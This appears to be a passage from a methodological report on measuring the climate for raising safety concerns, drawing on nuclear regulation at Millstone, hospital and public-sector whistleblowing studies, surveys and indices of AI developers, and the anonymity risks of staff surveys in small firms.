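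Afterwards, two people should sort the answers into categories independently, which researchers call coding. Suppose they label 50 accounts of silence as mainly "fear" or mainly "futility" and agree on 40 of them, or 80%. If each chose "fear" 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% by chance alone (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

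The coders' agreement score here is 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate, so the coders should sharpen their definitions and code the material again.

Someone should compare the interview accounts with emails, test logs and case files. These documents can confirm that a message went unanswered for three weeks, but they seldom show why. Requesting one person's file may reveal that the person gave an interview, so requesting all the files from a given period is safer.

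### The nuclear model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has used such methods for decades to promote a "safety conscious work environment". It defines this as one where employers encourage staff to raise safety concerns, review the concerns promptly, prioritize them by danger, resolve them properly, and tell the person who raised them the outcome. The definition therefore addresses the belief that speaking up is futile as well as the fear of doing so. Retaliation is illegal, but no regulation requires employers to create such an environment. The NRC nevertheless expects it of them, and *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommends ways to do so.

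A work environment is "chilled" if employees perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns, according to the NRC manual quoted in Atomic Insights' *Congressman Upton to Chairman Jaczko*. The cause may be a single event or a change of policy. When the agency finds signs of a chilled environment, it can send the operator a chilling effect letter asking what it is doing about the problem.

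The NRC can send such a letter even if nobody has broken a rule. In October 2000 it completed an investigation at MURR, a university research reactor in Missouri. It found no specific violation but confirmed that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management for fear of retaliation. In 2016 the NRC sent a letter about the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. According to an NRC blog post republished by Kearney (2016), the operator had to present a plan for improving the work environment and discuss it at a public meeting.

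The regulator itself has had similar trouble. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a 100-page internal study of reprisals against NRC staff who raised concerns or disagreed with the agency. The study's author had run the NRC's programmes for dissenting staff.

### Millstone

The NRC's most thorough use of these methods was at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. Staff had been sending the agency large numbers of safety concerns and complaints of retaliation since the late 1980s. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that the operator's own reviews had found much the same problems in 1991, 1995 and January 1996, including a lack of trust between staff and managers, but that the operator had not acted on them effectively.

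By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and from June none could restart without the Commission's approval. In October the NRC ordered the operator to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them, and to hire an independent monitor, subject to the NRC's approval.

The operator chose Little Harbor Consultants. NRC staff interviewed each member of the firm's team and required the firm and the team members to certify under oath that they were financially independent. The contract also barred the firm from working for the operator's parent company for 12 months after the order ended. According to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999), this ban was meant to stop the firm from writing flattering reports in the hope of future work.

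The monitors held structured interviews with 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group and department. They asked whether people were willing to raise concerns, whether they trusted the plant to handle them, and whether staff questioned what they were told. They also read case files, sat in on meetings and investigated alleged retaliation themselves. They used this evidence to rate 12 attributes of a strong safety culture on a five-step scale from red to green. A rating of red or "yellow minus", the two lowest, was unacceptable for restart.

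The NRC checked the monitors' work. Its evaluators read 18 case files on employees' concerns and found the investigations unbiased and the conclusions well supported, although the plant had closed one case too early. Staff whom inspectors interviewed in February 1998 expressed no reluctance to report problems to managers, the internal programme or the NRC.

In the summer of 1997, managers at the Millstone nuclear plant dismissed two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The operator's president told NRC commissioners that the company reinstated them after concluding that the dismissals were retaliatory, according to NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998). He also described repudiating the phrase "isolate the cynics" and having someone independent investigate where it came from. The plant then set up a board to review every proposed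 written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal. The board asked whether the action might be retaliation and whether it might frighten other staff even if it was justified. A separate panel of employees surveyed about 300 people each quarter and ran quick surveys after prominent incidents.

| Millstone measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's ratings of their leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 (November 1996) | 5.80 (November 1997) |
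| Groups or departments with a known problem | 33 (mid-1997) | 9 (March 1998) |
| Concerns sent to the internal programme | 96 (1996) | 199 (1997) |
| Share of those concerns upheld | 55% | 55% |
| Allegations sent to the NRC | 71 (1996) | 74 (1997) |
| Share of closed allegations upheld | 28% | 20% |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The number of problem groups fell partly because the plant had stopped listing problems that it caught early, and Callan warned that the count might no longer be useful. The leadership ratings rose as the leaders changed, with all but one of the officers and about 85% of the directors new to their posts since September 1996. The higher ratings therefore don't show that anyone learned to manage better, although replacing managers can also improve a climate.

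The NRC received more allegations about Millstone in 1997 than about any other nuclear site. NRC staff did not take this as a sign of failure, because managers were urging people to speak up and the plant's internal programme was receiving many more concerns than the agency. Workers sent the programme 1.4 concerns for every allegation to the NRC in 1996, and 2.7 in 1997. The increase suggests growing trust, but the programme had also expanded from three or four full-time staff to about 25 and could handle more concerns.

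One reactor restarted in July 1998. Six months later Travers recommended ending the outside oversight, since allegations to the NRC had dropped and surveys remained positive, but he noted "some fragility" in the programmes. The operator wanted to keep the monitors for periodic audits, and NRC staff, who thought the monitors had been suitably critical, did not object to lifting the 12-month bar. But a future monitor who expected the same exception would again have a reason to please the client. A later inspection, summarised in NRC's *Millstone Station Employee Concerns and Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection*, found the work environment generally healthy.

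Several independent kinds of evidence indicate that Millstone's climate probably improved. It is much harder to tell which change was responsible, because the plant changed almost everything at once and there was no similar plant to compare it with. The monitors called the resources involved extraordinary. Staff also knew the reactors would stay shut until the results were good, which may have led some to answer more favourably.

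### Why the number of reports is ambiguous

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has, how many of them staff notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose one company has 100 problems, and its staff notice 50 and report a fifth of them, which makes 10 reports. Another has only 40 problems, but its staff notice 30 and report four-fifths of them, which makes 24 reports, more than twice as many as the first.

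Edmondson came across this effect in a study of drug errors published in 1996. She expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer errors. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors or potential errors per 1,000 patient days. She also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

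Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Correlations were similar for the quality of working relationships (0.74) and for how well staff thought their unit performed (0.76). Having sicker patients did not explain the pattern. Edmondson concluded that staff in better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes.

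Two further results support Edmondson's interpretation. A second researcher, who had not seen the survey or error figures, observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units and ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in a punitive unit recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts.

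But with only eight units, chance could account for much of the difference between 0.79 and 0.31. The study also cannot show whether the open units made more errors than the others, fewer, or the same number, because, as Edmondson acknowledges, nobody knows how many errors went undetected.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports, supplied by the hotline provider NAVEX, from more than 1,000 US public companies. About 55% dealt with personnel matters such as harassment, 16% with business integrity and 8% with workplace safety. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did face them.

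*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, with over 900 companies. That version measured use by the number of reports and two other indicators. The table shows the differences associated with use that is one standard deviation higher.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
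|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. But the companies that used their hotlines more also tended to be more profitable and better governed, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch controlled for some of these differences, but they could not randomly assign companies to receive more reports. They also could not read the text of the reports, so they could not judge how serious the problems were. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety at an AI developer, since a dangerous model may break no law and harm nobody for years.

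*Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020), a later article for managers, argues more simply that more reports are a good thing. That goes too far for any single company. If reports about skipped tests triple after a rushed release, the most likely explanation is that people skipped more tests. A hotline may even do harm if reports have no consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, warns of this where employers punish misconduct only mildly.

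A low count is just as hard to interpret. Welch and Stubben say that some managers who dislike reports have changed the hotline's phone number. A company can learn more by comparing its reports with problems found independently, as Edmondson's investigators did with the charts. At an AI developer, an auditor could search a random sample of logs for shortened tests and then check how many of those tests an employee had reported.

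### Records of how reporters fare

Case files and personnel records are better evidence of how staff are treated than the number of reports is. AI developers do not regularly publish such figures, but an outside reviewer with access could compile them.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first answer and to a decision | Whether reporters wait for weeks without news | Closing difficult cases early improves the average |
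| Share of reports upheld | Whether investigators ever agree with reporters | A low share can mean weak reports or weak investigators |
| Later ratings, pay and promotion | Whether reporters suffer slow retaliation | Reporters may have differed from colleagues beforehand |
| Departures | Whether reporters leave sooner than others | Someone who resigns may conceal the reason |
| Remedies | Whether the company repairs harm it has done | Nobody records harm that the company denies |

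How quickly a company first responds to a report may affect what it learns. Welch and Stubben found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that people who send such reports often want to see who responds before saying more. An employee who sends a two-line message about a shortened test may never send the logs if nobody replies.

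Reviewers calculating the share of allegations upheld need to decide how to treat open cases. The NRC had upheld ten of the 74 Millstone allegations from 1997, with 24 still open. That is 14% of all the allegations, or 20% of those closed. Counting only penalties can be even less accurate. In a later review of three discrimination cases at Millstone, the NRC found enough evidence of discrimination in two, but a penalty count would have missed both because the NRC recommended no enforcement, as the operator seemed to have corrected the problem.

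Figures on pay, promotion and departures mean little without a comparison. Suppose 12 of 40 staff who reported concerns leave within two years, against six of 40 colleagues with similar jobs, ratings and length of service. The rates are 30% and 15%, but the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so chance could explain it. A company with only five reporters would learn almost nothing from the rates and have to examine each case.

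### Whistling While They Work

Australian researchers combined several of these sources on a large scale in a project called Whistling While They Work. They asked four groups about the same organisations: people who had reported wrongdoing, people who had seen it and said nothing, managers, and the staff who handled cases.

The first study surveyed public servants in 2006 and 2007. According to Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), the survey went to 23,000 people, and *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* reports that 7,663 in 118 agencies replied, about a third. Among those who had reported wrongdoing of public interest, 22% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. Managers were named by 18% and colleagues by 9%, with some people naming both. The rate of bad treatment by managers ranged from close to zero to 46% across agencies. The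 risk of bad treatment by colleagues was higher in work groups of fewer than 20 people.

These figures are well below Beri and Baker's 57–67% for famous whistleblowers, mainly because the survey also covered cases that never made the news. The survey didn't include former employees, but the researchers estimated that counting them would be unlikely to raise the total above 30%, even under very pessimistic assumptions.

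The survey also found that 29% of people who had seen wrongdoing they considered very or extremely serious neither reported it nor acted on it in another way. The figure ranged from under 10% in some agencies to over 50% in others. Their main reasons were that they expected no action or feared reprisals. Those who did report did so mainly because they were confident that someone would act. Managers and case-handlers at the 15 agencies that were studied more closely overestimated how much the promise of protection had mattered to those who reported. A company that asked only its managers what staff need might therefore focus on the wrong remedy.

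*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes the second study, which added private employers. The study collected answers from 17,778 people in 46 organisations. Of these, 5,055 had reported wrongdoing, and 3,604 managers and governance staff described the most serious case they knew of in which someone else had reported it. HRM, an Australian magazine, reported that 82% of the people who had reported wrongdoing had suffered some negative repercussion, such as stress or isolation, while managers and governance staff saw such repercussions in 66% of the cases they described. The two groups were not necessarily describing the same cases, so these figures do not directly contradict each other. Managers may also miss some repercussions, such as lost sleep.

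In the second study, 42% of reporters said their organisation had treated them badly, nearly twice the earlier 22%. But IBAC's *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing* reports that mistreatment in the public sector had changed little over the decade. The higher figure may therefore be due more to differences in whom the researchers asked, and how, than to worse treatment. Brown also thinks the sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the organisations already took whistleblowing seriously. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) reports a further analysis of more than 1,300 cases, in which more than half of the whistleblowers who had suffered serious repercussions received no remedy.

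### When the sources disagree

Suppose an AI developer with 2,000 staff surveys them and finds that 85% feel able to raise concerns. An outside interviewer then speaks to eight of its 40 safety testers, and six say they would not challenge a release date. The case records contain three reports from the past year, all answered within a week. In this invented example, all three results could be accurate even though they seem to conflict. The testers are only 2% of the staff, so the survey result would hardly change if every one of them were afraid. The records cover only people who reported. The company may handle formal reports well and still discourage the most important challenges, such as a tester's objection to a release date.

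Averaging the three results into a single "fairly good" rating would hide this. It would be better to interview more of the testers, report their survey answers separately if the group is large enough to protect anonymity, and ask what happened the last time someone questioned a date.

Other conflicts are about facts. A manager may say that the colleague who questioned the previous release asked to move teams, while the colleague says the manager forced the move. A written request from before the challenge would strongly support the manager. A request from two weeks afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because people also ask to leave when their manager has made the job unpleasant. Meeting invitations, performance ratings and teammates' accounts might show whether the manager's behaviour changed after the challenge. If that remains unclear, the reviewer should report both versions without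 choosing between them.

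## What has been measured at AI developers so far

Outsiders have studied the climate for speaking up at AI developers by interviewing staff, surveying them and grading the companies. Interviews and surveys can show what staff expect to happen if they raise a concern, but the people who answer may differ from their colleagues. Grades let readers compare whole companies, but the graders rely on documents, news reports and the companies' own answers, and do not ask staff what they expect.

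### Interviews with insiders

In 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. According to TIME, the company spoke with more than 200 experts for the report, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It described some of the employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies.

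One person thought their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their laboratory could not contain a human-level AI system, even though the laboratory thought such a system was possible in the near term. An expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory judged that it was adjusting models to pass safety evaluations whose questions it knew in advance. An employee who noticed this would face much the same choice as the engineer with the shortened test, since in both cases the official result looks better than the evidence justifies.

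Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive and a co-author, told TIME that many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. He called Gladstone a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers' worries. The researchers evidently wanted someone outside their company to know, but it is unclear whether they had first gone to a manager or used an internal channel.

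Gladstone's report is good evidence that some staff at leading developers had serious concerns they were reluctant to make public, but it can't show how many did. Only some of the 200 people Gladstone spoke to were employees, and the laboratories are unnamed, so the remarks can't be used to compare companies. Gladstone asked about dangers, not about how employers treat staff, and because it was arguing for government action, alarming remarks were the most useful to it. The conversations are mainly of historical interest because they took place before OpenAI's exit agreements became public and before any major AI company had published a whistleblowing policy.

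AIWI has asked insiders more directly about reporting. When it launched its campaign for published policies in July 2025, it reported from interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels, and suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One interviewee expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system but did not name the company.

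In these interviews, insiders described what they expected to happen if they spoke up, and they expressed both fear and a sense of futility. But AIWI didn't say how many people it meant by "many", and it campaigns for better protection, so people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to it. Every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies, and such complete agreement would be surprising in a random sample of several thousand people.

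The finding that staff did not know the procedures may also be out of date. Anthropic has since published a policy, OpenAI has published a longer one, and California now requires frontier developers to inform covered employees of their rights. A notice does much more to make people aware of a channel than to make them trust it.

Journalists' interviews provide some evidence about Google DeepMind. *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary of a Washington Post report, describes staff in London who felt intimidated by a broad non-disparagement agreement, which many had signed as a condition of employment. Dozens joined a discussion colleagues had organised about the clause. It was unclear whether Google would use the clause against staff, or legally could, but one employee thought it was meant to frighten people even if it was unenforceable.

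If that account is right, the clause deters people from speaking out even though no one has enforced it. But the account concerns public criticism, and the same people might be willing to challenge a release date in a meeting. The London office has at least 1,000 staff, so several dozen people would be only a few percent of them. The monitors at the Millstone nuclear plant could judge how widespread reluctance was because they interviewed people from every department, but the interviews at AI developers don't provide a basis for that judgment.

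### The AIWI and Coventry University survey

In 2026 AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division to take an online survey it had designed with Coventry University. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. The questions cover what concerns staff are aware of, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them.

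AIWI takes several steps to avoid learning who the respondents are:

- It uses LimeSurvey, an online survey service, and says that it records no IP addresses, which can identify an internet connection, and sets no cookies.
- It asks people to answer on a personal device and a private network. Someone who opens the page at work can scan a code and continue on their phone. This matters because an employer may monitor its own laptops and network, however careful the survey's host is.
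- Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.
- It stores any contact details separately from the answers.

People who would rather talk can book an encrypted video interview, using an email alias if they wish.

Anonymity makes it hard to know whether respondents work at these companies. An activist could pose as a frightened engineer, or a manager could pose as a satisfied one. AIWI therefore uses four checks. Its recruitment methods, which it does not describe publicly, give a first indication of where people work. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Finally, it searches completed surveys for contradictions and removes surveys that suggest bad faith.

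Suppose 200 people complete the survey and 160 of them work at one of the developers. If 95% of the employees but only 10% of the outsiders pass the knowledge questions, 152 employees and 4 outsiders remain, which raises the share of genuine respondents from 80% to about 97%. If half the outsiders pass, perhaps because a friend at the company helped them, 20 outsiders remain and the share is about 88%. The questions also wrongly exclude eight employees, probably including recent recruits, who make up much of the workforce at a fast-growing developer.

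Checks like these can conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it records movements within the form and nothing about the device, but an employee worried about being identified would want to know whether that is so. Recruiting through restricted links can also weaken anonymity. If only five people at a company received a link, a response through it would be good evidence that the respondent works there, but would also show that the respondent is probably one of those five.

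Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. This is reasonable assurance that the researchers treat participants properly, but it does not show that the questions reliably measure the climate for speaking up. Showing that would require the kind of testing researchers have done on the hospital questionnaires.

AIWI has promised to publish a report. Because it issued an open invitation, the results will probably be more useful for identifying barriers than for estimating how common they are. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation, so an ordinary response rate can't be calculated, and staff who had a bad experience have more reason to answer.

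Results for individual companies would need many more replies. If 60 people answered and 20 withheld their employer's name, the other 40 would average fewer than seven per company. The contractor for the FAA's safety survey would not have released results for a group that small. AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies, and tells staff that they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This should reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but it also means a job applicant can't use the results to find out whether people speak more freely at Anthropic or at OpenAI.

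A smaller project looks at AI safety organisations rather than AI developers. *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on an online forum, invites interns and other junior staff at these organisations to take a four-minute survey on rank and silence. Before asking for responses, the post argues that hierarchy probably silences people, which could influence the answers. Because the survey invites only junior staff, it cannot show whether they stay silent more than senior colleagues do.

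### The claim that 82% of AI workers stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

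The survey covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", although the headline described the result as silence on safety. A worker who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy in a sales presentation would count the same as one who withheld a dangerous test result. The wording also specifies a reason for silence, so it excludes people who stayed silent only because speaking up seemed futile. They could account for a large part of the silence that a safety team should worry about.

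The share of people who have ever stayed silent can be high even if silence is uncommon in any given month. If every worker had a 5% chance each month of withholding a concern, the chance of never doing so in three years would be 0.95^36, or 16%. So 84% of workers would have stayed silent at least once, and about 54% more than once. These results are very close to Movchan's, although the 5% is invented and real people differ far more from one another. A company where 5% of staff withhold a concern each month has a problem, but silence there is less common than the headline figure suggests.

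The 82% figure is close to one from other industries. Among the 40 employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, the comparable share was 85%. The two studies used different questions, and 40 people is a small sample, but the similarity is a good reason not to treat 82% as a sign that AI workers are unusually silent.

The term "AI workers" is also very broad, and could include both people who add a chatbot to a shopping site and people who test the most capable models. The headline and the key takeaways at the top of Mousicos' article don't specify how many people answered, how Movchan found them or which companies they worked for. Jasmine Wang's guess about the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" implies that frontier developers employ roughly 14,000 to 17,500 people. If there were, hypothetically, a million AI workers, a random sample of 500 would include only about seven to nine people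 from frontier developers.

Another result from Movchan's survey is also hard to apply to frontier staff. According to Mousicos, 72% of respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause the development of AI capabilities. But the "Pacing the Frontier" signatures, a rough sign of openness, represented perhaps 8–10% of frontier staff. Movchan may have surveyed a different kind of worker, or people may be much more willing to support such a step in a questionnaire than under their own names.

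A marketing agency benefits from the press coverage that surprising numbers attract. The 82% figure may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to check the questionnaire and details of the sample before relying on it. Without them, we can infer almost nothing from the figure about how often staff at frontier developers stay silent. The stated reasons are more useful as ideas to test. Blacklisting and lost equity are plausible fears in a field with few employers and large share grants, and a better survey could ask about both.

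### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in its July 2026 index. Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability area deal with whistleblowing. They cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company discloses, how good the policy is, and the company's "reporting culture" and track record.

The Future of Life Institute defines the last of these as whether the company climate makes employees feel they can safely report AI safety concerns, which is very close to a definition of speaking-up climate. But it bases its assessment on leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents, so it could detect a chilling effect only if someone had described the effect publicly.

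The Future of Life Institute surveys the companies rather than their staff. Its 2026 survey had 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The answers can reveal parts of unpublished policies, but the Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company's description of its hotline is also weak evidence of whether its staff would dare to use it.

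A panel of seven experts grades the companies on this evidence, each expert covering only the areas they know well. In 2026 they gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies failed. These grades also reflect the companies' legal structures, and the Institute does not tell the experts how much weight to give each indicator.

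Two reviewers could agree on every fact about how a company treats staff and still give it noticeably different grades because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose both give the company an A for its structure, an A for publishing its policy, a B for the policy's quality and an F for its track record. Weighted equally, these grades average 2.75 out of 4, about a B−. If the track record counts for half and the other three grades share the rest equally, the average is 1.83, between a C− and a C.

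The previous edition, from December 2025, shows how uneven evidence from public events can be. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute cited leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their own faces to help train a model. The leak suggests that some staff were uneasy and went to the press, but it doesn't show how xAI treats people who raise concerns. For Google DeepMind, the new entry was a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director, who alleged retaliation after he reported his supervisor's misconduct. The case was not about AI safety and came from a different part of Google.

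The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai had no public record of retaliation, disputes over agreements or leaks. This may be because staff there are content, because they are too afraid to speak, or because reporters cover the companies less. Despite the lack of reports, both companies failed on governance in the index in 2026.

Public events are more informative when they show a company acting against its own stated policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, a British member of parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had to abide by it. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's policy earned reasonable scores but the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and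 suppressing dissent in other ways. It advised Meta to align its culture with its policy.

Grades based on public events can also become outdated quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June, four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the dismissals. Graders learn how an employee was treated only if it becomes public, though colleagues may know within hours. The Institute accepts that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

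### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined even narrower evidence, the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. It scored them against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, includes a part on risk culture, where a commitment to let staff speak up would count.

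Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance was 20%, but a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 75%. Developers could therefore make much stronger written commitments by adopting those that others have already made. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score applies to an earlier version.

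Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice. A company could gain points for writing that it encourages staff to challenge decisions, even if everyone who had done so regretted it. Staff at a small laboratory might challenge decisions every day, but the laboratory would get no credit for this unless its framework mentioned it.

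Stelling and colleagues also found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. If the engineer's company had promised "appropriate" testing instead of ten days of testing, a report about the shortened test would look like a difference of opinion, and in California it would be harder to argue that the company had broken the law.

Staff may also have few independent people to approach. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. These scores are based on the companies' published frameworks, and a company might have such people without mentioning them.

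A company's documents and public events can both mislead graders about how safe it is to raise concerns there. Graders would probably rate a company with a full policy and no dismissals in the news above a rival that has published nothing and is being sued by a former sales manager. But an engineer who wanted to object to a release would be better off at the rival if its testers were the only ones who still dared to delay releases.

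### What each source measures

A developer could get better evidence about its own staff than any of these outsiders can, because it knows who works for it. It can invite everyone, calculate a response rate and compare the safety testers with other staff. A published survey would be most informative if the developer reported the exact questions, how many people it invited and how many replied, and let an outside body hold the answers.

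| Source | Basis | Policy, treatment or expectation? | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone interviews, reported by TIME | Private remarks by staff of unnamed developers | Expectation, in part | Some staff had serious concerns and feared losing influence |
| AIWI's interviews | Current and former insiders | Expectation | Some staff neither knew nor trusted internal channels |
| Press interviews at Google DeepMind | Staff in London | Expectation about public criticism | A contract can intimidate staff without anyone enforcing it |
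| AIWI and Coventry University survey | Staff of six developers who choose to answer | Mainly expectation | Which barriers respondents face, but not how common they are |
| Movchan survey, reported by Mousicos | "AI workers" in general | Past silence, and expectation as its stated cause | Ideas for better surveys, but no rate for frontier developers |
| AI Safety Index, policy indicators | Published documents and companies' answers | Policy | What companies promise and disclose |
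| AI Safety Index, track record | Leaders' behaviour and public events | Treatment, where it is publicly known | Whether known conduct contradicts a policy |
| Framework scores by Stelling and colleagues | Published safety frameworks | Policy | Which written commitments are missing or vague |

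## Whether these instruments work in small firms of specialists

Most of the questionnaires described so far come from hospitals and public agencies, many with thousands of employees. In a small firm, colleagues may recognise one another's answers, and a few replies can change the result. Suppose the engineer with the shortened test works at a firm of 60 people with six teams of ten, including an evaluation team that tests the firm's models. The firm sends everyone a questionnaire about speaking up, and 42 people, or 70%, answer it.

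### Recognising people from their answers

The questionnaire asks for each person's team, grade and sex. Six teams, three grades and two sexes make 36 combinations for 60 people. If people were spread across these at random, about 11 would have a combination that no one else shared. Asking for length of service in four bands as well would make 144 combinations, and about 40 people would then be unique. Anyone with the raw answers and a staff list could identify most of the respondents.

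Written comments can identify people even without these questions. The NHS, Britain's public health service, surveys its staff in England every year through outside contractors. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2025 NHS Staff Survey Guidance for Participating Organisations* requires contractors to remove names, dates of birth and contact details from comments before passing them to an employer. Contractors may sort comments by department only if there are at least nine, and must make sure nobody can trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff. These rules would do little to protect the engineer, because a comment that a ten-day test stopped after four days contains no name but could have come from only a few people.

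Surveys usually protect anonymity in their scores with a minimum reporting group, the smallest number of respondents for which results are shown. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality offers a patient safety questionnaire for medical offices. Sorra, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *AHRQ Medical Office Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, recommend reporting an office's results only if at least five people have replied. They also advise against surveying an office with fewer than five staff, unless it belongs to a larger organisation, because staff may doubt that they are anonymous and may not answer honestly. They suggest that small offices use the questions to start a discussion instead.

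Other surveys set different minimums. The NHS hides results for groups with fewer than ten responses, to protect people and because such small numbers are unreliable. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that surveyed US federal staff in late 2025, reported on an agency only if it had at least 30 respondents, according to its *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology*.

In 2024, the US government's survey of its own staff showed results for a demographic group only if at least four of its members had replied. The *2024 Office of Personnel Management Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report* describes an extra rule. Suppose 100 people reply and only two are senior leaders. If the survey showed every group except the leaders, a reader could subtract those groups from the total and learn how the leaders answered. In such a case, the Office of Personnel Management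 (OPM) hid the results for all the groups. If two groups were too small, it hid only those two, since subtraction would reveal only their combined answers.

### Recovering a hidden score

The same subtraction works on teams. Suppose the firm of 60 hides the results of any team with fewer than five replies and gives its managers this table.

| Team | Replies | Feel safe raising a concern |
|---|---|---|
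| Sales | 9 | 7 |
| Operations | 8 | 6 |
| Product | 8 | 5 |
| Training | 7 | 5 |
| Security | 6 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 4 | Hidden |
| Whole firm | 42 | 27 |

The five visible teams account for 38 replies and all 27 people who feel safe, so the evaluation team must have had four replies, none from anyone who feels safe. A manager who knows that the engineer took part therefore knows that the engineer did not report feeling safe.

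Survey companies have rules to prevent anyone from working out individual answers, but the rules have gaps that matter in a small firm. Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide* explains that its survey tool needs five responses to show a team's score. If only one team falls short and it has a single response, the tool also hides the next-smallest team, so that nobody can calculate that person's score. If the team has two responses, the tool still shows the next-smallest team, because it would be difficult to work out both individual scores. But a reader could still work out the pair's average, and either of the two could then use their own answer to find the other's.

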